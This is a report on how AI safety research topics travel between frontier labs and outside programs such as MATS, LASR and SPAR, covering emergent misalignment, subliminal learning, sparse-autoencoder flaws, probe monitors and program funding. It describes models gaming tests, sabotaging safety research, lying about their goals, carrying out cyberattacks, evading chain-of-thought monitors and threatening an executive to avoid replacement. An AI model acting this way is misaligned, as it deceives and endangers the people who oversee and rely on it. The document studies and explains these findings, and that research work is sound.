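The strongest latent, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona," responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other strong latents were related to sarcasm. o3-mini's chains of thought also fit this explanation, as the model sometimes wrote that it was adopting a "bad boy persona."

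Training may strengthen a whole persona because the text a model learned from describes many people who are malicious in general, but hardly any who are kind and honest except when they write Python. It may therefore be easier for training to make the assistant malicious in general than malicious only in its code. In his talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Evans put more weight on incentives: the training rewards malice in one area and does nothing to maintain good behavior elsewhere. Both explanations can be true.

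Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), training on 120 examples of secure code brought the measured misalignment back to zero. They suggested using latents as an early warning. The toxic persona latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas the ordinary test showed misalignment when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

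Wang and colleagues at OpenAI called their experience a "positive update" on sparse autoencoders, three months after DeepMind's team had given the technique lower priority. The two judgments don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI needed hypotheses about why a model's behavior had changed, and DeepMind's team had not given up on using sparse autoencoders for that purpose.

Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues published *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Its last two authors and supervisors were Nanda and Rajamanoharan of DeepMind, so it may well have been another project from Nanda's MATS stream. Wang and colleagues report that the team got 40% misalignment from a model with 14 billion parameters while keeping 99% of its answers coherent. This made the problem much easier to study without a lab's resources, and OpenAI recommended the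 team's open models to other researchers.

### From bad data to ordinary training

*Persona Vectors*, from summer 2025, brought the subject into Anthropic's fellowship. Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi did the work as fellows, and their co-authors included Evans and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Chen, Arditi and colleagues started from a named trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, whereas OpenAI had searched through millions of latents for relevant ones.

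Researchers had a model answer questions under instructions to show a trait, and again under instructions to avoid it. They subtracted the average activations for the second set of answers from the average for the first to get a persona vector, a direction inside the model that corresponds to the trait. Researchers can watch whether the model is drifting in that direction, or check in advance which training examples are likely to push it there.

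The fellows also tried to keep the model from becoming evil by adding the vector *during* training and removing it afterwards. Adding the vector makes the model more evil while it trains. If this already produces the evil behavior that the model would otherwise learn from the data, training doesn't have to change the model itself as much.

All of these experiments used data that someone had made bad on purpose. A developer would worry more if the effect appeared when nobody intended it. Wang and colleagues ran an early test of this on models that had learned to get good scores by cheating, which is called reward hacking. One version of o3-mini eventually cheated on about 80% of its programming tasks by tampering with the tests. It scored zero on the main measure of misalignment, but it became more likely to remove safety checks and to claim it had used tools it couldn't access.

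Later in 2025, Anthropic extended this work, using training similar to what it gives the models behind its coding product. Some of the programming tasks had flaws that let a model cheat, and a Claude model learned to do so. According to Evans's account in 80,000 Hours, it then developed many kinds of bad behavior unrelated to coding. When the researchers had it help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. When a user asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it really wanted reward, then told the user it wanted to be helpful.

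This study was an important addition because it showed that the problem could arise in a lab's ordinary training, not only in a strange experiment. An outside nonprofit could hardly have done the study, because it required a lab's training setup.

### Limits on the effect

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In a 2026 Anthropic study, Qi, Wright and colleagues responded by training a version of Claude, which they called Hacker-Opus, on the most flawed tasks they could find. The model never carried out unauthorized cyberattacks before it learned to cheat, but it did so readily afterwards, including in a simulation of the Hugging Face case.

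But as Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* explains, Hacker-Opus was no worse than ordinary Claude when a task had nothing to do with hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could get it to misbehave more widely only by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader easy to see. Its bad behavior mostly stayed within graded tasks, whereas in Betley's experiments bad behavior had spread to conversations about dinner parties and boredom.

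Astral Codex Ten connects the difference to Betley's control in which the user asks for insecure code. If a model treats hacking as part of passing its training, it might not learn to see itself as a villain. Developers already use a similar technique called inoculation prompting. They tell a model during training that a certain kind of cheating is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to be dishonest in general. Qi and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting to labs as one of several precautions, and the Center on Long-Term Risk has also worked on it.

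A misaligned model can still pass a test that lacks the cue that triggers its misbehavior. In the subtitle of a later post, *Conditional misalignment*, Evans warns that mitigations can hide the problem behind contextual cues. Hacker-Opus appears to be an example, since a developer who never mentioned grading might have concluded that it was safe.

Researchers outside the big labs have also questioned how common the original effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided most of the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. These results are hard to reconcile with the 40% rate in a 14-billion-parameter model, unless the choice of data and the length of training matter a great deal.

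*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to cure misaligned models almost instantly, largely because the good and bad responses differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior. OpenAI's remedy of 120 examples might have a similar weakness, although the experiments differed and nobody seems to have checked.

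The persona explanation has held up better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested it at the University of Bonn on four open models. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features related to deception, sarcasm and jailbreak personas. Adding single features to aligned models raised misalignment to as much as 62%. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The university team was testing a lab's explanation of a finding that had come from a nonprofit.

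### Owls in the numbers

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on number sequences written by an AI that had been told to be evil, and the model became misaligned. Those numbers might have contained hints that a person could spot, such as 666. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, happens even when there seem to be no such hints.

The experiment uses two copies of a model. The researchers give one copy, the teacher, a strong preference for owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982." They remove any output that isn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the rest. The student becomes more likely to choose owls when asked for its favorite animal, although the word never appears in this training data. Anthropic says misalignment can also pass from teacher to student this way, despite rigorous filtering.

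The effect occurs only when the teacher and student share the same base model. This suggests that the numbers carry traces of the teacher's particular weights. If they contained a secret message about owls, a different model could presumably learn to decode it.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. In a simplified version, the teacher and student begin with identical weights, and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount, *d*. Its output on any given input then changes by about *Jd*, where *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small training step to match the teacher's output, its weights move in the direction *JᵀJd*. The overlap between the two changes is:

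*d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0*

A square can't be negative, so the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or doesn't move along it at all. This is true whether the input is about owls, numbers or anything else. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* is different too, so the expression is no longer a square and the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem covers the direction of one small step, but whether a student ends up with a noticeable liking for owls depends on the details of training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small addition to a model and leaving the original weights unchanged. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works,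 so outsiders can't easily test the LoRA explanation on those models.

Evans was a mentor to Anthropic's fellows, so the project combined a nonprofit's line of research with a lab's fellowship. There is no public record of who first proposed the topic. But it did not clearly match anything on Anthropic's list of recommended directions, and it followed naturally from the experiment with evil numbers, so it seems more likely to have come from Evans's circle than from Anthropic's existing plans.

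This is some evidence that a lab's fellowship can take up outside researchers' questions as well as spread the lab's own. The opportunity was fairly limited, because Anthropic had to accept Evans as a mentor and judge the project suitable. Anthropic also has an obvious reason to care about the result, since developers often train new models on text that older models wrote.

### Did outsiders set the agenda?

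The dates support the view that the labs took up a finding from outside. Truthful AI's paper came out in February, and the first work by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers followed in June. OpenAI said it was building on Betley's study. Evans knows of no theory that had predicted the effect. Truthful AI, a nonprofit, found it by accident, which makes it hard to argue that it was carrying out a lab's plan.

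The labs also had relevant evidence in their "helpful-only" models, which answer every request so that the labs can measure dangerous abilities. While following up Betley's work, Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to people who had asked harmless questions about their lives. According to Evans, Anthropic also found that some of its helpful-only models were partly misaligned, which it had not intended or realized. The labs might have noticed these problems eventually, but they were already using the models before outside research gave them a good reason to look.

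A skeptic could reply that the labs chose to take up this finding. They were also already interested in the general subject. In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic had found that training models to game their instructions in obvious ways sometimes led to subtler kinds of gaming. Anthropic's January 2025 list included the effect of a model's persona on its behavior in new situations. On this view, Truthful AI used data and models from the labs to supply a striking answer to a question the labs had already made important.

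Each lab also followed up the finding with a sensible question that came from its own concerns rather than from Truthful AI. OpenAI asked whether developers could use latents as a warning of bad training, and Anthropic asked whether flawed programming tasks could corrupt Claude.

The labs' existing interest helps explain why they reacted within months, but it doesn't explain the finding itself. Hundreds of possible projects fit under a heading like "how persona affects behavior," and none of the labs had publicly proposed training a model on insecure code and then asking it about unrelated subjects such as dinner parties. Truthful AI changed which of those projects seemed worth doing, but it couldn't make a lab do any of them or decide how the lab would use the results.

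Researchers inside and outside the labs also work together. Hubinger led the paper that supplied the insecure code, gave OpenAI feedback on its persona study, and co-authored the work on Hacker-Opus. Evans and Lindsey also commented on OpenAI's draft, and they worked together on *Persona Vectors*. Johannes Treutlein, a first author of an earlier paper from Evans's group, now works at Anthropic. The labs might have taken longer to notice the same result from an outsider without such contacts.

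Emergent misalignment is a finding that the labs took up. Outside researchers have presumably made other discoveries that no lab pursued, and those are harder to find because no famous papers build on them. If the labs ignored nine equally good findings for each one they adopted, they would still be deciding most of what gets studied. To find out how often this happens, someone would need to list promising outside results before anybody knows which ones the labs will use, and check a year or two later what became of them.

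## LASR Labs and SPAR

SPAR publishes its list of projects before any of them start, so the list includes work that will fail or go unnoticed. A sample of famous results, such as emergent misalignment, would leave that work out. LASR Labs produces few enough papers that its best ones can be examined individually. No frontier lab runs either program. Kairos runs SPAR, and LASR appears to belong to the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, since it has given applicants an Arcadia Impact email address.

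### How LASR chooses its projects

People apply to LASR as a whole, often before they know who the supervisors will be. The deadline for the round starting in January 2027 was September 20, and LASR Labs said in its call for applications that it would announce the supervisors in the next couple of months. Applicants go through a skills assessment and an interview.

Fellows spend the first week, called week 0, studying a handful of possible projects and how each might reduce risk. They then state their preferences, and LASR sorts them into teams of three or four. Each team has 12 weeks to write and submit a paper.

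LASR tells applicants that choosing a question is often "the highest-leverage" research decision. But by week 0, someone has already cut the options to a handful, all focused on existential risk and a concrete account of how AI could cause it. LASR doesn't seem to have described how it selects supervisors, as MATS has for its mentors, or said who writes the project proposals. Supervisors probably suggest most of the topics, while staff decide which supervisors to invite. Those invitations matter a lot in such a small program, since replacing one supervisor may change a fifth of the research if LASR runs five projects.

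LASR's latest call names nine supervisors from its current and previous cohorts:

| First-listed employer | Supervisors |
|---|---|
| UK AISI | David Africa, Magda Dubois, Satvik Golechha |
| Google DeepMind | Callum McDougall, Bartosz Cywinski |
| Apollo Research | Felix Hofstatter |
| FAR.AI | Stefan Heimersheim (also Google DeepMind) |
| University of Cambridge | Dmitrii Krasheninnikov (also Anthropic) |
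| Arcadia Impact | Andrew Draganov |

Two of the nine supervisors (22%) work at labs if only their first employer counts, and four (44%) do if any employer counts. UK AISI supplies at least as many supervisors as any lab.

Some supervisors have been involved with LASR Labs for more than one round. Krasheninnikov was also listed as a supervisor for the summer 2025 and winter 2026 rounds. Golechha co-wrote a LASR paper in 2024 before becoming a supervisor, which is the kind of career the network reading would predict.

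### Three papers at NeurIPS

LASR says it had three papers in the main conference of NeurIPS 2025, including one oral presentation. NeurIPS records support this for two of the papers. *A is for Absorption*, by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), appears among the December 4 talks in *Oral 4A Language Model 2*. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), appears in the main track of the conference proceedings.

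The third paper is almost certainly *CoT Red-Handed*, which tests whether a model's misleading written reasoning can fool a monitor. *Unfaithful Reasoning Can Fool Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Arnav, Bernabeu Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a LASR project supervised by Mary Phuong. ML Anthology's *Whittingham, Hannes* lists the venue as NeurIPS 2025 but does not give the track.

The three papers came from more than one cohort. Chanin's team released its paper in September 2024, and the other two came out in June 2025. LASR Labs said that NeurIPS had accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort, which would fit if the cohort wrote four papers and the two from June were the ones accepted.

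### When a latent goes quiet

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues showed that penalizing active latents when training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can make latents misleading when one concept is a special case of another. Nanda's fellows also tested SAEs.

Suppose an SAE has a latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short." Both should be active on the word "short." If each active latent adds a penalty of λ, the total is 2λ. But the SAE can build the "starts with S" information into the "short" latent and leave the general one off, which reduces the penalty to λ and still reconstructs the activations perfectly. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

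They first produced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. The researchers then changed the data so that feature 1, present in 5% of inputs, appeared only alongside feature 0, present in 25%. The SAE's latent for feature 0 then stopped activating whenever feature 1 appeared. If the other two features each appear in 5% of inputs, this change reduces the average number of active latents per input from 0.40 to 0.35. They also proved that absorption lowers the SAE's loss in this kind of hierarchy.

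The team then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs. They chose a task with an obvious right answer, naming a word's first letter, so they knew exactly when a latent should be active, which is much harder to determine for a concept like deception.

Latent 6510 looked like a good detector of words that start with S. It scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines how often a detector is right when it responds with how many true cases it catches. But it didn't respond to "short," while latent 1085 did. Latent 1085 pointed in the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as strongly as latent 6510, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that information.

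To check that this affected the model's behavior, the researchers switched off latent 1085, which damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other latent did. After they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The information about the letter had therefore moved into the latent for "short".

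They measured how common the problem was with this formula:

Absorption rate = absorbed cases / cases an ordinary linear probe gets right

The team counted a case as absorption only when the usual first-letter latents did not activate and a single other latent clearly took their place. This test misses cases where several latents share that role, so the true rate is probably higher. Absorption appeared in every SAE the team tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained themselves on small Llama and Qwen models. It tended to be more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents. No Gemma Scope SAE matched the ordinary probe at identifying first letters.

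The experiments covered only spelling, so they don't show how often a latent for deception or bias would fail to activate. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has moved the information elsewhere. But the cause isn't limited to spelling, because many concepts that matter for safety have special cases. If a latent responded to most kinds of lying, but a more specific latent responded to one kind in its place, a developer might trust the general latent and miss that kind.

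### Where the question came from

Researchers at Anthropic had described a related effect, feature splitting, in 2023. In a larger SAE, a latent for "math" may split into latents for algebra and geometry. Users can still find all the pieces, so splitting isn't necessarily a problem. Anthropic's researchers had also noticed in 2024 that latents missed more cases than expected. They had no good explanation, and Chanin and colleagues offered a partial one.

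The labs therefore supplied the earlier observations and most of the SAEs, but none of the paper's six authors listed a lab as their employer. Four were LASR fellows, Golechha was independent, and Joseph Bloom listed LASR and Decode Research. No lab seems to have asked for the study, which found a basic fault in a method that labs were spending heavily on.

It would be an exaggeration to call this lab-directed research. SAEs weren't only a lab project either, since an independent group also published an early paper on using them with language models. But the fellows were improving the field's understanding of an already popular method. A study of an unfashionable method would be better evidence that LASR widens the range of topics.

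The paper did affect later work at LASR. McKenzie and colleagues cite it, along with the negative results from Nanda's fellows, among their reasons for using probes instead of SAEs.

### A cheap monitor, and two labs that noticed

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. A probe takes far less compute than an AI monitor that reads every conversation, because it uses activations that the monitored model has already computed. The team targeted high stakes because they are closely related to risk and because models tend to be more deceptive under pressure.

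McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples across subjects such as health and finance. They removed examples that relied too much on giveaway words like "emergency," then trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical records and requests for harmful advice. GPT-4o labeled these too, and human annotators agreed with its labels 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time.

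The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91, about as good as monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used roughly a millionth of the compute. Training on 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used raised the average to 0.94. With 256 examples, the probe beat every monitor in the comparison, though the researchers didn't give the fine-tuned monitors the same extra training.

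A probe with a high average score can still make many mistakes. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, while the best AI monitor caught 55%. If 10,000 of a million conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 4,300 of them and wrongly flag 9,900 others. It also wrongly flagged a harmless message about leaving through "emergency exit doors" and missed some unethical requests that used ethical language, such as "responsible money laundering."

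The researchers therefore proposed using a probe as a first filter. The probe scores every conversation, and a larger model also assesses the ones with the least certain scores. In one comparison, sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as sending it all of them.

Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since cited the work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), about Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks, compares its method of training probes with the fellows'. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites the fellows' paper as prior work, and its researchers worked with a Google team that was adding probes to Gemini products.

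LASR probably didn't give the labs the idea. DeepMind's team had already compared probes for detecting harmful requests in March 2025, and Anthropic published its own work on cheap monitors at about the same time as the fellows. OpenAI employees were also studying probes. LASR's team seems to have contributed evidence to work that several labs were already doing.

The labs had little formal control over the project. LASR has received £230,010, according to Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*, and it funded the four first authors. Their supervisor, Krasheninnikov, listed only a Cambridge affiliation on the paper. Arthur Conmy of DeepMind gave advice, as he did for many other projects in this small field.

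### SPAR from the mentor's side

LASR recruits people and then matches them to projects, whereas SPAR starts with a project. A prospective mentor proposes three months of work, and fellows apply to that proposal. SPAR tells mentors that they "get assistance with their projects," which describes the arrangement more candidly than most programs do.

A mentor's proposal to SPAR must suit part-time fellows and explain clearly how the project would reduce catastrophic risk. SPAR gives less experienced mentors less freedom to propose something new. Junior graduate students and MATS fellows have to stay close to their existing research, while senior graduate students, academics and lab professionals can propose anything within SPAR's subject areas.

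Once SPAR accepts a proposal, the mentor decides what to ask applicants and how many to take, if any. SPAR advertises the project, handles the administration, can help pay for computing power, and requires regular written reports from fellows.

Four fellows working 12.5 hours a week give their mentor 50 hours of work for two to ten hours of supervision. Inexperienced fellows get less done per hour than the mentor would, but their work lets the mentor try ideas there otherwise wouldn't be time for.

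Some mentors let fellows help choose the topic. Aaron Scher of MIRI offered to supervise a fellow's own idea if it was highly relevant to his team's work. Two other mentors listed 40 possible topics on AI's effects on knowledge and moral progress. Usually, though, fellows choose a mentor's question by applying to work on it.

In autumn 2025, SPAR's most popular project got 249 applications and its least popular got five. SPAR says that prestigious organizations usually attract more applicants. A lab employee can therefore be choosier than an unknown academic, even if each leads only one project. But the academic's project can still go ahead with a few good applicants, so demand alone doesn't decide which projects run.

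### Who leads the 137 projects

SPAR's spring 2026 list has 137 projects, led by about 100 people. The table counts each project once, by its first listed mentor and affiliation.

| Lead mentor's affiliation | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and think tanks | 59 | 43% |
| Universities and academic institutes | 44 | 32% |
| Independent | 10 | 7% |
| Companies other than frontier labs | 8 | 6% |
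| MATS | 7 | 5% |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 | 3% |
| Frontier labs (both Google DeepMind) | 2 | 1% |
| Government (UK AISI) | 1 | 1% |
| Unclear or not stated | 2 | 1% |

A few classifications were judgment calls. One mentor listed both a PhD from Cornell and a job at a company called Engram, and the table classifies them by the job. It puts a freelancer at Redwood under nonprofits. One of the two unclear cases lists "ARIA," which might be the British government's research agency.

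The order in which people list their affiliations can also affect how their projects are classified. Charles Martinet leads six projects, four for an Oxford institute and two for a French nonprofit, so he appears in two rows. Emil Ryd and Keshav Shenoy list Oxford before the Anthropic Fellows Program, so their two projects fall under universities. If every project with a lab employee or an Anthropic fellow among its mentors counted as lab-connected, the total would be eight, or 6%.

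Even that broader figure is well below the labs' share of LASR's supervisors, and below the minimum of 14% for MATS. Many SPAR projects are about biosecurity, international agreements or law, where fewer lab researchers work. Still, most of SPAR's mentors clearly don't work at frontier labs.

The table is weaker evidence that the mentors form separate communities. Eleven of the lead mentors' entries list MATS or Anthropic's fellowship first. Uzay Macar, who co-wrote *Thought Anchors* in Nanda's stream, leads two projects as an Anthropic fellow. Andy Arditi, who worked on *Persona Vectors* as an Anthropic fellow, counts under universities because he lists Northeastern. Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke, who helped discover emergent misalignment, both mentor from the Center on Long-Term Risk. David Africa and Andrew Draganov also supervise at LASR. Counting by employer puts these people in several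 different rows, although they have worked in the same few programs.

### Where the problems come from

The mentor's employer isn't enough to show where a problem came from, but SPAR's short project summaries allow a rough check. SPAR labels 44 of the 137 projects "alignment" or "AI control." Two of those are about law and governance, which leaves 42 technical projects.

Five of the 42 summaries clearly take a lab's paper, benchmark or technique as their starting point:

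| Project | Starting point | Lead mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection of agentic misalignment | Anthropic's study | UC Berkeley |
| Awareness of context in AI agents | A Google DeepMind benchmark | Independent |
| Stress-testing inoculation prompting | A technique Anthropic uses in production | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| Predicting when inoculation prompting works | The same technique | MATS |
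| Proving safety properties of guardrail models | Constitutional classifiers, an Anthropic method | University of Birmingham |

Those five projects make up 12% of the sample. Four more are on subjects the labs have helped make prominent. Two are about model specs, one is about alignment auditing, and one extends the work on emergent misalignment, citing both the original finding and Anthropic's later study. Including these four brings the total to nine, or 21%.

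These are judgment calls based on a few sentences per project, and the true share could be higher. Africa's project, for instance, builds on papers by Chua and Irpan, but its summary doesn't give their employers. The share also depends on the choice of labels. An interpretability project outside the sample would build AI agents to read attribution graphs, the method that Anthropic's fellows helped release, but its summary doesn't mention Anthropic.

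Most projects in the sample seem to have other starting points. Joar Skalse wants a mathematical definition of how "agentic" a set of goals is. Another project tests whether models trained on AI safety literature become more deceptive. Mentors also return to their own earlier work, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT does with a coding agent.

### A university project on a lab's threat

In the first project in the table, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of UC Berkeley want to detect the deception and power-seeking described in Anthropic's agentic misalignment research. They plan to build a "neural circuit breaker" that recognizes a harmful intention inside the model and stops the agent before it acts.

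They would use representation engineering, a way of finding and changing patterns in a model's activations. A typical version would go like this:

1. Run an open model through scenarios where it sometimes deceives people and sometimes doesn't.
2. Record its activations in both cases, and find a direction that separates them.
3. Watch for that direction while the model works as an agent on new tasks.
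4. Halt the agent, or alter its activations, when the signal passes a threshold.

If an agent finds an embarrassing email about the executive who is about to replace it, an ordinary monitor might not detect a problem until the agent drafts a threat. A circuit breaker might detect it before the agent writes anything incriminating.

Anthropic defined the threat in its agentic misalignment study. Song and Sun chose to combine that work with representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues had described earlier, in 2023. Song and Sun could also decide what counts as success. There is no indication that Anthropic asked for the project or paid for it.

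Starting from Anthropic's scenarios could still affect the result, because a detector developed only on them might work best on Anthropic's test. If other models treat those scenarios as dramatic fiction, as Kutasov and colleagues argued Claude did, the detector could learn to recognize fiction instead of harmful intentions. The fellows could test this by including dramatic stories in which the model behaves well and dull office tasks in which it behaves badly.

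### Why employer and origin need separate counts

A count by employer would misclassify all five projects in the table of lab starting points, including the Berkeley project, as fully independent of the labs, because no lab employee leads any of them. It would make the opposite mistake with Elizaveta Tennant's project, the only one in the sample led by a lab employee. Tennant lists Google DeepMind first, but she also lists University College London, and she proposes to extend her own earlier research on teaching agents moral principles through games.

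A mentor's employer pays their salary, may limit what they can publish, and might influence which projects they consider worthwhile. The origin of a problem shows whose description of the risk the project adopts. The two measures don't always match. A lab employee can bring a question from a PhD, and an academic can adopt a lab's description without any pressure from the lab, perhaps because it comes with ready-made scenarios and reviewers will recognize it.

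Researchers also change affiliations after a paper is written. Krasheninnikov now lists Anthropic alongside Cambridge, but that doesn't make the 2025 probe study an Anthropic project.

A project can have several origins, which makes credit hard to assign. In the absorption study, Anthropic had described feature splitting, DeepMind had built most of the SAEs, and the fellows identified the fault. The most useful test of who set the agenda is who decided that the question was worth answering. By that test, LASR's team mainly set the agenda for the absorption study, while the Berkeley project's mentors and Anthropic shared that role more evenly.

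A project can also start from a lab's work without helping the lab. The project on stress-testing inoculation prompting aims to find the drawbacks of a technique Anthropic already uses. Anthropic might welcome the results, but it would have less reason to publicize unfavorable ones.

### How much SPAR publishes

SPAR says past fellows have published at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference. It doesn't seem to have reported what share of its projects lead to a paper, so there is no good way to compare its output with that of MATS or LASR.

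A lower rate for SPAR than for LASR would be unsurprising. Four SPAR fellows working 12.5 hours a week put about 650 hours into a 13-week project, while four LASR fellows working 40 hours a week put in 1,920 hours during the 12 weeks after they choose a topic. LASR also requires every team to submit a paper. It reported that four of its five groups in 2023 had papers accepted by a workshop or conference.

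Some SPAR projects aren't meant to produce academic papers, so they would count as failures if judged by conference acceptance rate. One would produce one-page explainers for French decision-makers. Another would build relationships with scientists and officials concerned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life.

Other projects last more than one round. The mentor who wants AI agents to read attribution graphs is extending a tool from an earlier SPAR project, and the project based on DeepMind's benchmark follows up on work by previous fellows. A paper from either might appear long after the original fellows have left.

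## Who pays for the programs

Coefficient Giving has funded MATS, LASR Labs and SPAR, which choose their research in different ways. Anthropic pays for its own fellowship. No frontier lab appears to be a major donor to the other three programs. If lab money influences them, it probably does so indirectly, through the people whose fortunes fund the grants.

### MATS and its main donor

MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists the gifts that MATS has received since it became an independent charity in 2024. Its cash income more than tripled in a year:

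| Donor | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | $4,042,029 | $20,011,710 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | $1,500,000 | $450,000 |
| Founders Pledge | $584,000 | None |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | None | $289,000 |
| Foresight Institute | $70,000 | None |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | None | $68,294 |
| Vanguard Charitable and Schwab Charitable | $44,000 | $50,000 |
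| Manifund | $8,365 | $10,400 |
| Tanmay Khattar (an individual) | None | $12,000 |
| Total | $6,248,394 | $20,891,404 |

Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It provides most of the money that Coefficient directs, so the table combines the two. Together they gave 65% of the cash MATS received in 2024 and 96% in 2025.

The 2024 figure for Coefficient's share may be too low. BERI managed MATS's finances before 2024, so some of its $1.5 million could be money it was already holding for MATS. The blogger deathisbad, who mapped the field as a paid contractor for MATS, writes in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* that BERI also helps Coefficient administer grants. If all of BERI's money originally came from Coefficient, Coefficient's share would be 89%. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records that Coefficient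 also awarded $2,381,609 to a separate organization in May 2024 for two MATS cohorts. MATS's list leaves out this grant.

The largest grant to MATS is probably one from May 2025. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists it as $23,648,000 over two years, in wording that appears to be the funder's own. Longterm Wiki collects grant data from other sources, and it marks this entry as having failed a source check. The figure is still very likely right, because MATS received $11,823,980 from Coefficient in July 2025, which is $20 less than half the reported grant. MATS has listed no cash gifts for 2026, when the second half would presumably arrive, but the list may be out of date.

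In an appeal for donations on behalf of MATS, Ryan Kidd described it as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" and said that each additional fellow cost $40,800. Without money from Coefficient and Good Ventures, MATS would have had about $880,000 in 2025. At Kidd's figure, that would pay for 21 additional fellows, but only if other funding already covered staff and offices. MATS had 98 fellows in the summer of 2025.

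AI companies have given MATS products and research grants, but the list shows no cash from them. Anthropic gave API credits worth about $35,000 in late 2024, and Google gave an academic award worth about $100,000 for using Gemini in November 2025. Thinking Machines gave research grants, for which MATS lists no dollar value. In March 2026, OpenAI gave access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding tool Codex, worth an estimated $120,000. The gifts with a stated value total about $255,000, or about 1% of the cash MATS received in 2024 and 2025.

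Some individual donors remain unidentified. Vanguard Charitable and Schwab Charitable manage giving accounts for other people, so either gift could have come from a lab employee. Coefficient also directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, and MATS doesn't say whose money it received through Coefficient.

### LASR Labs and Kairos

Open Philanthropy said LASR Labs' grant of £230,010 was specifically for its fellowship. At the current stipend of £15,000, the grant would cover stipends for 15 fellows, about one cohort, and leave £5,010. LASR also provides food, office space and flights, so it must have other income. Some of this probably comes through Arcadia Impact, which received £1,256,600 for a London office, effective altruism groups and several AI safety projects. Open Philanthropy named LASR among these projects but did not say how much of the money LASR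 would get.

It is unclear what share of its budget Kairos, SPAR's parent organization, spends on SPAR. Kairos first received $886,285 from Open Philanthropy for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship for AI safety groups. Its current grant from Coefficient, $50 million over two years, is 56 times as large, but it covers support for university groups, a residency, workshops and a new incubator as well as SPAR. If Kairos spent half of the grant on SPAR, and SPAR took 500 fellows in each of four rounds, that would be $12,500 per fellow, but the real figure could be much lower.

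Kairos also distributes money to others. It announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that it was taking over Open Philanthropy's funding for people who organize university AI safety groups. Some students who once applied to Open Philanthropy now apply to Kairos, a grantee of Open Philanthropy, which adds another decision-maker but not another source of money.

### What an Anthropic fellow costs

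Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the budget for its fellowship, but its advertised terms allow some rough arithmetic. Four months is about 17⅓ weeks:

Stipend: $3,850 × 17⅓ weeks ≈ $66,700

Computing power: $15,000 × 4 months = $60,000

Total per fellow ≈ $127,000

Total for 200 fellows ≈ $25 million

Anthropic has probably spent about as much on its own fellows as the field's main funder committed to MATS in its largest grant, $23.6 million, or slightly more. The periods are similar, as Anthropic's first fellows were due to start in March 2025.

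The estimate applies mid-2026 terms to every fellow, although the pilot lasted six months and may have paid differently. Some fellows won't use their whole computing budget, but the estimate also leaves out benefits, office space, recruitment and the time of Anthropic's mentors, which would be expensive to replace.

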